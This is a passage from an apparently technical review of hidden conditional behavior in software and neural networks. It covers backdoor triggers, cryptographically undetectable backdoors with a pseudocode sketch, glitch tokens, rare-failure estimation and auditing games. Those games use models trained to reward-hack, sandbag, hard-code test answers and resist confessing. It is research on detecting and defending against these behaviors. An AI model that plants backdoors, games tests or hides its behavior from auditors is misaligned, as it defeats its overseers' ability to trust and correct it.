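Planted and unplanted triggers can look the same from outside, and Tao and colleagues' definition deliberately covers both. But they arise differently. An attacker can choose any phrase and train the model to respond to it, so a planted trigger need not be related to the model's normal work. An unplanted trigger has to depend on something the model learned from ordinary data. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that recognizes cows partly by the grass around them.

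The parts that respond to an unplanted trigger are therefore probably in regular use, which makes them a poor match for a local intron. A word that makes a review seem negative presumably affects the score whenever it appears, just as the useless "utions" connection in Anthropic's small transformer acts on every "IN". Tao and colleagues' results can't show whether the parts are in regular use, because a successful patch doesn't reveal which parts of the network it acts on.

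The distinction also causes trouble for detectors. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65 of the 315 weaknesses. In each round of the TrojAI tests, between 1% and 14% of the clean models were wrongly flagged as backdoored by at least half of the competing teams. Reese and colleagues suspected that these models had natural weaknesses but did not confirm it. In some rounds, the models had undergone unusually strong adversarial training, which may instead explain the false positives.

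A related problem is that a user who checks each input for a trigger, instead of inspecting the model, may reject many harmless inputs if the model turns out to be clean. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting the Unseen*, tested two detectors of this kind on images. Both ranked a triggered image above an ordinary one about 80% of the time in a backdoored model, but did no better than chance in a clean model, where the trigger has no effect.

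Evolved programs are another place to look for unplanted conditional behavior. An untested branch, like the one in Nordin and Banzhaf's squaring program, could contain code more elaborate than returning 0, but selection never scored its output, so nothing shaped it into a useful or harmful routine. None of the genetic programming studies described earlier found a local intron with an organized hidden function. Most measured program size and success rates, so they could have missed a rare case. Evolution could produce a close equivalent of a planted backdoor if someone scored programs on triggered cases during the search and left those cases out of the final tests. During the search, however, the branch would be working code, not an intron.

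## Reports of unused parts that ran in deployed systems

Unused code can also cause damage by accident. Code left over from an earlier purpose ran under conditions where it had never been tested at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 and on the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Language models have a milder version of the problem in vocabulary entries that training barely updated.

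Such reports show that unused parts can cause failures in working systems, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because investigators study accidents and nobody counts the firms whose old code never ran again. Also, people wrote the code at Knight and on Ariane 5, and each piece once had a purpose, whereas unused parts in learned programs often never had one.

### Knight Capital

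Knight's order router took customers' orders for shares and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had filled each one. The US stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated a failure of the router. Its report, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the failure to a feature called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped it once the customer's order was full. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program, which left Power Peg with no way to stop, and did not retest it. Mutations damage disconnected code in evolved programs in much the same way, without affecting the score.

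In July 2012, Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on August 1. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the missing copy.

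From about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which sent orders in rapid succession without stopping. Senior staff saw a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could halt trading.

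While engineers searched for the cause, the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so incoming orders activated it there too.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of stock it had not meant to buy, and it had sold short about $3.15 billion of other stocks. It lost over $460 million. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight also agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, without admitting or denying the findings.

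Both routes of activation occurred. A new kind of input activated the old code on the eighth server, where the program had not changed. On the other seven servers, the old code became active after a modification that removed the new code. Before 2012, Power Peg was effectively a global intron, provided that no valid order carried the old flag. Knight turned it into a local intron by giving the flag a new meaning.

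Even thorough testing of Knight's new code could not have revealed a fault on a server that lacked that code. The SEC found that retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have exposed the missing counter, and that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the accident.

### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its launch sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a calculation that served no purpose after lift-off.

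Ariane 5 carried two identical guidance units, one active and one in reserve. Before launch, each unit ran an alignment function, which calibrated its motion sensors on the assumption that the rocket was standing still. On the older Ariane 4, this function kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, including the first part of the flight. This let the crew restart a countdown halted in its last seconds without repeating the alignment, which took at least 45 minutes. The feature was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the software stayed almost the same, presumably because engineers were reluctant to change something that worked.

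One step of the function converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't be larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the number exceeded that limit. The software then shut down the unit's computer, as its specification required for any such error. The reserve unit failed first, and the active one a fraction of a second later for the same reason. The main computer then treated the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned sharply and broke apart. The alignment function would have stopped by itself about ten seconds later.

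Engineers had looked for this type of error and found seven variables that could overflow. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that each had either a physical limit or a large safety margin. This was true of the horizontal-speed variable on Ariane 4's flight path, but the board found no evidence that anyone had used flight-path data to check this.

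The supplier tested the guidance unit rigorously for environmental conditions but never on a simulated Ariane 5 flight path, because the project partners had agreed to leave that path out of the unit's specification. Full simulations of the flight included the path but used software stand-ins for the guidance units. The project had originally planned to include the real units but dropped that plan in 1992, partly because it considered them fully tested and partly for technical reasons, such as the limited precision of the test signals. After the accident, a simulation with the units' software and the real flight path reproduced the failure, so one behavioral test with the right input would have been enough to reveal it.

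This was activation by input, since the software was practically the same as on Ariane 4 but the flight path was new. Unlike Power Peg, the alignment function ran on every flight, so a record of which code had run would not have shown it as unused. The same is true of the extra neuron in the introduction's squaring network.

### Tokens that training barely touched

Developers set a language model's vocabulary before training the model. They usually start with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merge the most common neighboring pair in a sample of text into a new token. If that sample differs from the training text, a string can get its own token but almost never appear in the training text.

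Reddit usernames are a well-known source of odd tokens. Willison reports in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that GPT-4 wrote "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL" when users asked it to repeat " davidjl", with a space in front. Merging tokens also leaves fragments in the vocabulary, such as " TheNitrome", which kept its own token after a further merge produced the username " TheNitromeFan" (Land and Bartolo, 2024, *Fishing for Magikarp*). Several odd tokens in the vocabulary of StarCoder2, a model for programming, came from a single file that demonstrated very long variable names.

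The model looks up a row of weights, called an input embedding, for each token in its text. The row of a token that never appears in training gets no gradient, like a dead neuron's weights, so it either shrinks towards zero under weight decay or stays at its small starting value. When a user types that token, the later layers receive numbers they never learned to use.

The output side is different. The model has a second row of weights for each token, which it uses to score that token as the next one. In plain gradient descent, this row changes at every step by the rule

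*w*(next) = *w*(now) − *η* × (*p* − *y*) × *h*,

where *η* is the learning rate, *h* is the model's final internal state, *p* is the probability it gave to the token, and *y* is 1 if the token was correct and 0 otherwise. For a token that never occurs, *y* is always 0, so every step pushes the row away from *h*. All such tokens move in a similar direction, and the model learns to give them extremely low scores. This helps explain why it may be unable to repeat one. Some models use the same row for input and output, and in those an unseen token's weights don't stay near their starting values at all.

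Land and Bartolo use both effects to find these tokens. They look for unusually small input rows if the rows are separate, and for rows pointing in the same direction as the average row of known unused tokens if the rows are shared. They then prompt the model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary and count a token as confirmed if its probability stays below 1% in every prompt. When they tested nearly the entire vocabulary of OLMo v1.7, an open model, the shortlist contained over 90% of the tokens that failed.

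Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1–1% of a model's vocabulary. Their number seems to depend heavily on how well the vocabulary matches the training text. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose developers built its vocabulary from its own training text, had 10 confirmed tokens. OLMo v1.7 used nearly the same vocabulary with different training text and had 178.

In a model's vocabulary, undertrained tokens that a user can type are local introns, and tokens that no text can produce are global introns. Cohere's Command R models had over 1,400 global introns, all emojis that the developers had added by hand. Changing the software that splits text into tokens could make such a token reachable, an example of activation by modification. All the failures that users saw were cases of activation by input.

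Land and Bartolo don't describe the developers' tests, but ordinary tests use far less text than training does, so they were unlikely to contain such rare strings.

### Whether recent models still have them

Models from 2025 and 2026 still fail on some tokens, though it is less clear how many of the failures come from undertraining. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population". It answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The meanings are close enough that the model had probably learned something about the token.

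Finke found the word by examining gpt-oss, a model with public weights and almost the same vocabulary as GPT-5. About 936 of its roughly 200,000 tokens had very small input rows, as expected for tokens that never occurred in training. Nearly all of these were reserved for special purposes or stood for single bytes. But many strange tokens, including Chinese advertising phrases, had unusually large rows. Finke asked GPT-5 to translate 50 of the Chinese tokens, four times each. It translated some correctly every time but failed every time on others.

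A search for small rows would therefore have missed many of the problematic tokens. Some of these tokens may have appeared in training too rarely for the model to learn them properly. AdamW magnifies the updates to rarely used weights, which might explain the large rows, but Finke did not test this.

In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in ten models. Qwen3.8-27B failed to repeat 16,884 of its 248,320 tokens, or 6.8%, and Gemma-4-31B and GLM-4.7-Flash each failed on about 8%. These figures are not comparable with the earlier 0.1–1%, because the new test counted any inexact repetition as a failure and included tokens that Land and Bartolo had excluded, such as incomplete characters. By this test, Llama 3.1 8B had 11,733 bad tokens, while Land and Bartolo had confirmed only 556 in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size.

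Most of the failures seem to come from the tokens, not from the strings they represent. Tang and colleagues replaced each bad token with a sequence of ordinary tokens that spell the same string, without changing the model. On average, this fixed 85% of the tokens that had failed a test of repeating, spelling or counting characters.

### Aviation's rule for leftover code

Civil aviation has a rule for code like Power Peg. Under the software standard DO-178C, developers derive tests from requirements and, for the more critical software, measure which code those tests run. If the tests never run some of the code, the developers have to find out why. A test or a requirement may be missing. Otherwise, the code is usually dead or deactivated.

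Dead code is code included in aircraft software by mistake. It implements no requirement and can't run in any configuration of the aircraft, and developers must remove it. Developers include deactivated code deliberately, but it isn't meant to run in the current configuration. An example is code for an option on a different aircraft model. They may keep it if they show through analysis and testing that it can't run by accident.

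Power Peg was closer to deactivated code, because Knight had knowingly left it in place. Under aviation's rule, Knight would have had to show that nothing could switch it on, and reusing its flag would have invalidated that evidence. The rule helps less with Ariane 5's alignment function, which was supposed to run in flight. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board recommended a stricter principle, that "no software function should run during flight unless it is needed".

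A trained network has no list of parts to which such a rule could apply. Developers write requirements for its behavior, but no requirement corresponds to a particular weight. In many networks, nearly every weight takes part in every calculation, so processing a single sentence would run almost all of the "code". Developers can record which neurons stay inactive, but an inactive neuron may activate on the next input, so they can't tell whether it is dead, deactivated or needed for a rare case.

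The vocabulary is an exception because developers can test its entries one by one. But a token that works alone may fail in combination with others, and Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary allows about 62 billion ordered pairs of tokens.

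## What mathematics says behavioral testing can establish

A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token triggers, far too many to test one at a time. Packing many phrases into each prompt barely helps. A prompt of 1,000 random tokens contains 997 four-token phrases, so a million such prompts cover about a billion phrases, and the chance that a particular trigger is among them is about 1 in 6 billion. Random search therefore can't rule out a hidden trigger, but tests can put an upper bound on how often a program fails in ordinary use.

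### Rice's theorem and the cost of search

The mathematician Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no general method can decide whether a program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, no method can determine, for every program meant to square numbers, whether it ever returns a wrong answer. For the same reason, software testers can't always identify equivalent mutants, which are altered copies of a program that behave the same as the original.

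Rice's theorem matters less for neural networks, because it concerns programs that can run forever and use unlimited memory. A network with a fixed number of weights and a maximum input length does a finite amount of computation on each of a finite number of inputs, so a tester could in principle try them all. In practice there are far too many. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calculates that GPT-2 Small's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of only ten tokens. A computer running a billion tests per second since the Big Bang would have covered less than one in 10²⁰ of them.

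The theorem also allows proofs about particular programs. For example, anyone who reads the three-line squaring program from the introduction can prove, without running it, that it fails for every number above 100.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a program fails on a fraction *p* of uses, and a tester tries *N* uses drawn at random from the same source. The chance that all *N* tests pass is

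(1 − *p*)ᴺ ≈ *e*^(−*pN*).

If *p* is 3/*N*, the chance of passing all *N* tests is about *e*⁻³, or 5%. A program that fails more often than that has a less than 5% chance of passing them all. So if a program passes all *N* tests, its failure rate is below about 3/*N* at 95% confidence. The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct limit. It isn't the probability that this program is safe, which also depends on what the tester knew beforehand.

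| Clean tests | Upper limit on failure rate | Failures per day at the limit, with 100 million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

After passing 10,000 tests without a failure, a popular chatbot might never fail, or it might fail 30,000 times a day. The limit on the failure rate doesn't depend on the program's size or how much unused code it contains, but it assumes that the tester notices every failure. If the tester misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6/*N*.

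Language models add another source of chance, because the same prompt can produce different replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 replies per request, at least one was harmful for 74% of them. An automated judge graded the replies. If it wrongly flagged just 1 in 10,000 harmless replies, it would flag at least one reply for 63% of the requests even if every reply were harmless. However, it flagged replies to only 17.9% of the requests for Olmo 3 7B, so false alarms probably don't explain most of the increase for Llama.

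In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA applied this kind of reasoning to software that controls aircraft. Such software may need a failure rate below one per billion hours. By the 3/*N* rule, confirming that would take 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, which is about 340 years on 1,000 computers. Butler and Finelli concluded that extrapolating from the falling failure rate as engineers fix bugs would still take far too much testing.

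Butler and Finelli also considered running several separately written versions together, so that the system keeps working when one fails. If each of two versions fails in one hour out of 100,000, and their failures are independent, both fail together in one hour out of 10 billion. But if just 1% of one version's failures coincide with the other's, both fail together in one hour out of 10 million. Butler and Finelli argued that nobody could confirm independence at such low rates without the same impossible amount of testing. Software may still be extremely reliable even if no test could demonstrate it.

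Testing is easier for chatbot developers in one respect, because they can run many tests in parallel. A service used 100 million times a day produces 300 million replies in three days, although a person or a program still has to judge them.

The 3/*N* limit also requires the tests to be a random sample of real use. Suppose a fraction *q* of real uses are of a kind that the tests never include. All of those could fail, so the limit becomes

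(1 − *q*) × 3/*N* + *q*.

If *q* is 1%, 100 million uses a day could include a million failures, however many tests the developers run. Real use can also drift from the tests as users find new purposes for a model or attackers look for weak points. A model that recognizes tests can break the assumption even if the prompts are realistic. Each limit applies only to the version the developers tested, so further training makes the old tests much weaker evidence.

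### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A model's builder can deliberately hide a branch from testers. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that hires an outside firm to train a program for approving loans. The program does well on the bank's tests, but the firm keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the program approves it.

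"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" defines a backdoor as two procedures. The first trains a classifier and produces a key, and the second uses the key to alter any input slightly so that the classifier gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient method can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size. A black-box tester can only try inputs and look at the answers, as in behavioral testing, while a white-box tester can also read every weight.

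A simple password would make a poor backdoor, because the classifier has to contain the password in order to check for it, and a white-box tester could read it there. Goldwasser and colleagues use a digital signature instead. The attacker has a secret key that produces a signature for any message. A matching public key lets anyone check a signature but doesn't help them to forge one. The attacker treats part of each input as a message *m* and the rest as a possible signature *z*, then adds a branch to the original classifier *h*:

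```
if z is a valid signature of m then return the opposite of h(m, z)
return h(m, z)
```

To activate the branch, the attacker signs *m* and replaces *z* with the signature. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature.

The branch is a local intron because some valid inputs activate it, but finding one without the secret key would require forging a signature. Even a tester who spots the branch in the code can't find such an input in any practical amount of time. Spotting the branch does reveal the tampering, however, so the proof of undetectability covers only black-box testers. The proof applies to any training method and assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on the same unproven assumption.

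For white-box testers, Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectability only for some simple networks. One has a single hidden layer and takes its answer from the sign of

*w*₁ cos(2π(*g*₁·*x* + *b*₁)) + *w*₂ cos(2π(*g*₂·*x* + *b*₂)) + …,

where the *g*'s and *b*'s are random and training sets only the *w*'s. The attacker follows the prescribed training method but chooses the *g*'s so that adding a secret list of numbers *k* to any input shifts every *g*·*x* by about a half, ignoring whole numbers. Since cos(2π(*t* + ½)) = −cos(2π*t*), every term changes sign, and so does the answer.

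These *g*'s look random to a tester. Telling them apart from truly random numbers would require solving lattice problems, which cryptographers believe are hard and which underlie many post-quantum encryption methods. Every neuron in this network also contributes to ordinary answers, so counting dormant components would not reveal the backdoor. One weakness is that anyone who sees an input before and after the alteration can subtract one from the other to get *k*.

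The white-box proofs do not cover almost any of the networks used in practice. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that they apply only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, whereas the weights of a pretrained model follow no known formula. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that someone without the key can attack the cosine network more effectively than the attacker can by using the key.

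Their own backdoor works in deep networks and is harder to detect, since even a tester with unlimited computing time can do only slightly better than guessing. But the first layer must again consist of random weights that training never changes. The backdoor also has a different effect, in that anyone with the key can take any input and find a very different one that produces almost the same output.

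*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended the white-box result to networks trained by any method, provided the developer obfuscates the finished network. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand, which a company might do to protect trade secrets. The proof needs a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes any two programs of the same size and behavior look alike. An attacker can't adjust the last digits of a language model's input, so Kalavasis and colleagues propose hiding the signature in the wording of the prompt.

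They describe these constructions as purely theoretical, and indistinguishability obfuscation is still far too slow for practical use. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the honest networks in this result must contain obfuscated circuits too. The proof therefore shows that a backdoor can be hidden among networks that are already unreadable, which is less surprising than hiding one in an ordinary network.

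### What the theorems leave open

The cryptographic backdoors all need an attacker who designs part of the network or controls its random numbers. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only add examples to the training data can't create such a backdoor. If training on 1,000 labeled examples teaches a model to recognize a class of triggers, a defender with 1,000 such examples can run the same training and get a recognizer. A check that is infeasible to learn, such as one for signatures, is therefore equally infeasible to install by adding training examples.

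Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7–9 billion parameters. When the secret rule depended on a single position in the input, the attacker could install it and the defender could reconstruct it. When learning the rule meant solving a hard cryptographic problem, neither could do better than chance. The proof assumes that the defender already has examples of triggers, which may be the hardest thing to get. It also applies to reconstructing the rule, not to detecting that a backdoor exists. Even so, it suggests that ordinary gradient descent is very unlikely to produce a signature check by accident.

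Defense against backdoors is provably possible for some kinds of program. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a game in which an attacker changes a function's output on a trigger but almost nowhere else. The defender must then decide whether a given input is the trigger. The defender has a chance because the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. If the function is easy to learn, the defender can train a copy on its answers to ordinary inputs. Those inputs almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy will probably respond to the trigger as the function did before the attack. The difference between the two outputs then exposes the backdoor.

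Christiano and colleagues prove that every class of functions that is efficient to learn is also efficient to defend. The reverse isn't true, and decision trees of moderate size are easier to defend than to learn. But if indistinguishability obfuscation exists, no efficient defense works for all circuits of moderate size. Neural networks can implement such circuits, so in that case no efficient defense works for every network either. The networks that training produces may be much easier to defend, but nobody has proved this.

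A defender may also be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest averaging the classifier's answers over several copies of an input, each with random noise added. Two inputs that differ by much less than the noise then get nearly the same result, so a small secret alteration has little effect. The defender needs to know roughly how large the alteration can be, because too little noise leaves the backdoor working and too much makes the classifier useless. An attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a larger alteration.

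Further training is a less dependable remedy against such an attacker. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network, with one extra layer and a similar overall size, so that it computes the same function but every gradient is zero. Gradient descent then leaves the network unchanged, whatever the new training data. A client could instead demand proof that the developer ran the agreed training procedure. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because the white-box attack changes only those.

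### Forecasting failures from near misses

A prompt that gets a safe reply in a test may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this chance for every test prompt and extrapolate from the ten highest values. They assume that log(−log *p*) is linear in log *n*, where *p* is the chance for the riskiest of *n* prompts. In the invented example below, the number of zeros in the odds therefore halves each time the number of prompts rises tenfold.

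| Number of prompts | Chance that the riskiest one produces the behavior |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 |

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest chance that any one of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would elicit the information. The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. However, the average error across settings was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. About a third of the forecasts underestimated the risk, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

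In most of these tests, the behavior was a single fixed sentence, whose probability takes little computation to calculate. A smaller experiment with sampled replies also gave accurate forecasts. The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the sources differ.

The forecasts also depend on near misses. A backdoor that responds only to an exact phrase may produce none, because prompts without the phrase have almost no chance of activating it. In that case the straight line would describe only other failures. Less exact triggers might produce near misses, since Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor.

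### Estimating probabilities too small to count

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate failure rates far too low to measure by direct counting. They generated random prompts from fixed recipes and asked how often a small transformer would choose a particular next token. They ran each model on over 4 billion prompts to establish the true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, so direct counting would nearly always have given zero.

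Their most accurate methods use importance sampling, which makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose 1 in a million ordinary prompts produces the token. A tester changes how prompts are sampled so that half of them produce it, which makes each of those prompts 500,000 times as likely as before. Counting each success as 1/500,000 then gives an average of ½ × 1/500,000, the original 1 in a million.

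Another method works without finding any prompt that produces the token. It splits the network's final internal state into two parts, assumes the parts vary independently, and recombines parts from different runs. This turns 65,000 runs into over 4 billion artificial combinations.

In the largest model, which had four layers, the best importance-sampling method was typically wrong by a factor of about 5. The recombination method was wrong by a factor of about 9, and giving the same estimate for every token was wrong by a factor of about 14. These figures understate the errors a tester should expect, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester would not normally have.

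Importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that causes the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled summary of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, but a tester can still estimate the hash's probability by treating the outputs as random. The same approach would correctly estimate that random inputs almost never activate a signature backdoor, but an attacker who has the key could still activate it.

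In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) ran the same tests and found that importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method tended to overestimate. Their method breaks a rare event into more likely steps. If each of four steps has a 1 in 100 chance once the previous one has happened, the whole event has a 1 in 100 million chance. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied more from token to token. They conclude that the best method depends on whether a missed danger or a false alarm would do more harm.

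Other recent work uses larger models and estimates the chance of a bad reply to one fixed prompt. Angell and colleagues push a model's internal state towards harmful replies, sample from the altered model, and correct for the change. With 500 samples they could estimate chances of around 1 in 10,000, and they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall than direct counting. Yang and colleagues alter the model's weights instead. For GPT-2 Small and events rarer than 1 in 10 million, 95% of their estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. Each estimate took only 128 samples, after a separate training run to find the alteration. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unaltered and devote more of their samples to partly written replies that seem likely to lead to the event.

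An accurate risk estimate for one prompt may be little help in predicting the risk from a similar one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword the harmful requests without trying to defeat the safety training. Rewording one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful reply from about 1 in a million to 19%. Still, they could use estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest risks among the rest, which came from the same source.

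It may eventually be possible to estimate rare failures without running any tests. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate how the distribution of inputs changes from layer to layer of a network. In networks with four hidden layers, this method was sometimes over 100 times as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation, and its advantage grew as events became rarer. But the networks had random, untrained weights, and the inputs were random numbers drawn from a bell curve. A trained language model has far more structure, and nobody can write down a formula for the distribution of prompts its users will send.

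## Trials of evaluation methods on models with known hidden behavior

Software developers who can't try every input often measure how much of the program their tests run. Researchers have proposed a similar measure for neural networks, but it is a poor guide to faults. A more direct way to judge an evaluation method is to try it on a model with known hidden behavior. In such trials, even the best methods miss many planted behaviors.

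### Neuron coverage

Almost any input runs nearly all of a neural network's code, so *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed measuring test coverage by neurons instead of code. Neuron coverage is the percentage of neurons that at least one test input activates. A standard test set of 10,000 handwritten digits activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

However, full coverage may be easy to reach, depending on the network and how active a neuron must be to count as covered. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100% coverage, and reports that unusual behavior still appeared after full coverage. Finer measures divide each neuron's range of activity into sections and count how many the tests reach. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes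 several of these measures, and its title states the main finding.

*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that raising neuron coverage made tests worse. Tests with higher coverage found fewer defects, looked less natural, and drew a more skewed set of predictions from the network.

Earlier studies had credited high coverage with finding faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that those studies probably found faults because they also searched for adversarial inputs, which are altered to make the network fail, and that the rise in coverage was incidental. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Transformer-based Language Models* (2026) finds that adversarial inputs add more coverage than ordinary ones in language models too. But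 this doesn't mean that a tester who raises coverage will find inputs that cause errors.

A small example shows how every neuron can fire while a conditional behavior stays hidden. Let *x* be 1 if a prompt mentions a bank and 0 otherwise, and let *y* be 1 if it mentions a Tuesday and 0 otherwise. Three neurons compute

A = ReLU(*x*), B = ReLU(*y*), C = ReLU(1 − *x* − *y*),

and the network adds *w* × (A + B + C − 1) to its output.

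| Prompt mentions | A | B | C | Added to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A bank | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A Tuesday | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | *w* |

The first three prompts activate all three neurons, so coverage is 100%, yet *w* could have any value. A stricter measure could track which pairs of neurons fire together, and would show that A and B never had. But a layer of 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs, and finding a behavior that depends on three features could require checking some of the layer's 167 billion triples.

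### Blind audits

When auditors examine an ordinary model and find nothing, they can't tell whether they missed something. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 post from Anthropic, describes a way to check, called an auditing game, in which one team trains a model to have a specific flaw and investigators who haven't been told what it is try to find it. An AI agent described in the post found 7 of 10 planted behaviors.

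In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a game in which four human teams studied a model that had learned to exploit errors in the automated scoring used to train it. Three of the teams discovered this, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic later released an open version of the model and reported that it withstands black-box attacks. In another 2025 game, run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

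Human auditors can't repeat an audit of the same model once they know what it hides, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users or defending the dignity of inanimate objects. They planted each behavior with either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents that described the model behaving that way. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess when questioned, which made 56 models in all.

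The agent questions a model at length and then makes ten guesses about what is wrong with it. A run succeeds if any of the ten is right. The table shows the success rate when the agent had ordinary chat plus one extra tool, with 16 runs per model.

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Many varied openings for the model to continue as raw text | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts that make the model write the user's side of the conversation | 53.2% |
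| Many varied first words that the model's reply must begin with | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of 50 conversations from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal signals to make it more honest | 22.3% |

For the top three tools, a helper model wrote the varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own, the same techniques did no better than plain chat. The agent never tried raw-text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The honesty tool did harm because it often made models claim faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

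Success also depended on how the experimenters had trained the target. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The hardest group had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing. On that group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that look inside the network raised average success on the easiest group from 40.2% to 46.9%, but slightly reduced it on models with the stronger training. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group is most like a future commercial model with a real problem, so a tool that does well on one group may give false confidence.

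The agent missed some behaviors even though it had evidence of them. One model cheated at impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the test cases. An internal tool detected features related to competitive programming, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more excitable as a conversation went on. The agent had summaries that described exactly this but mistook it for flattery.

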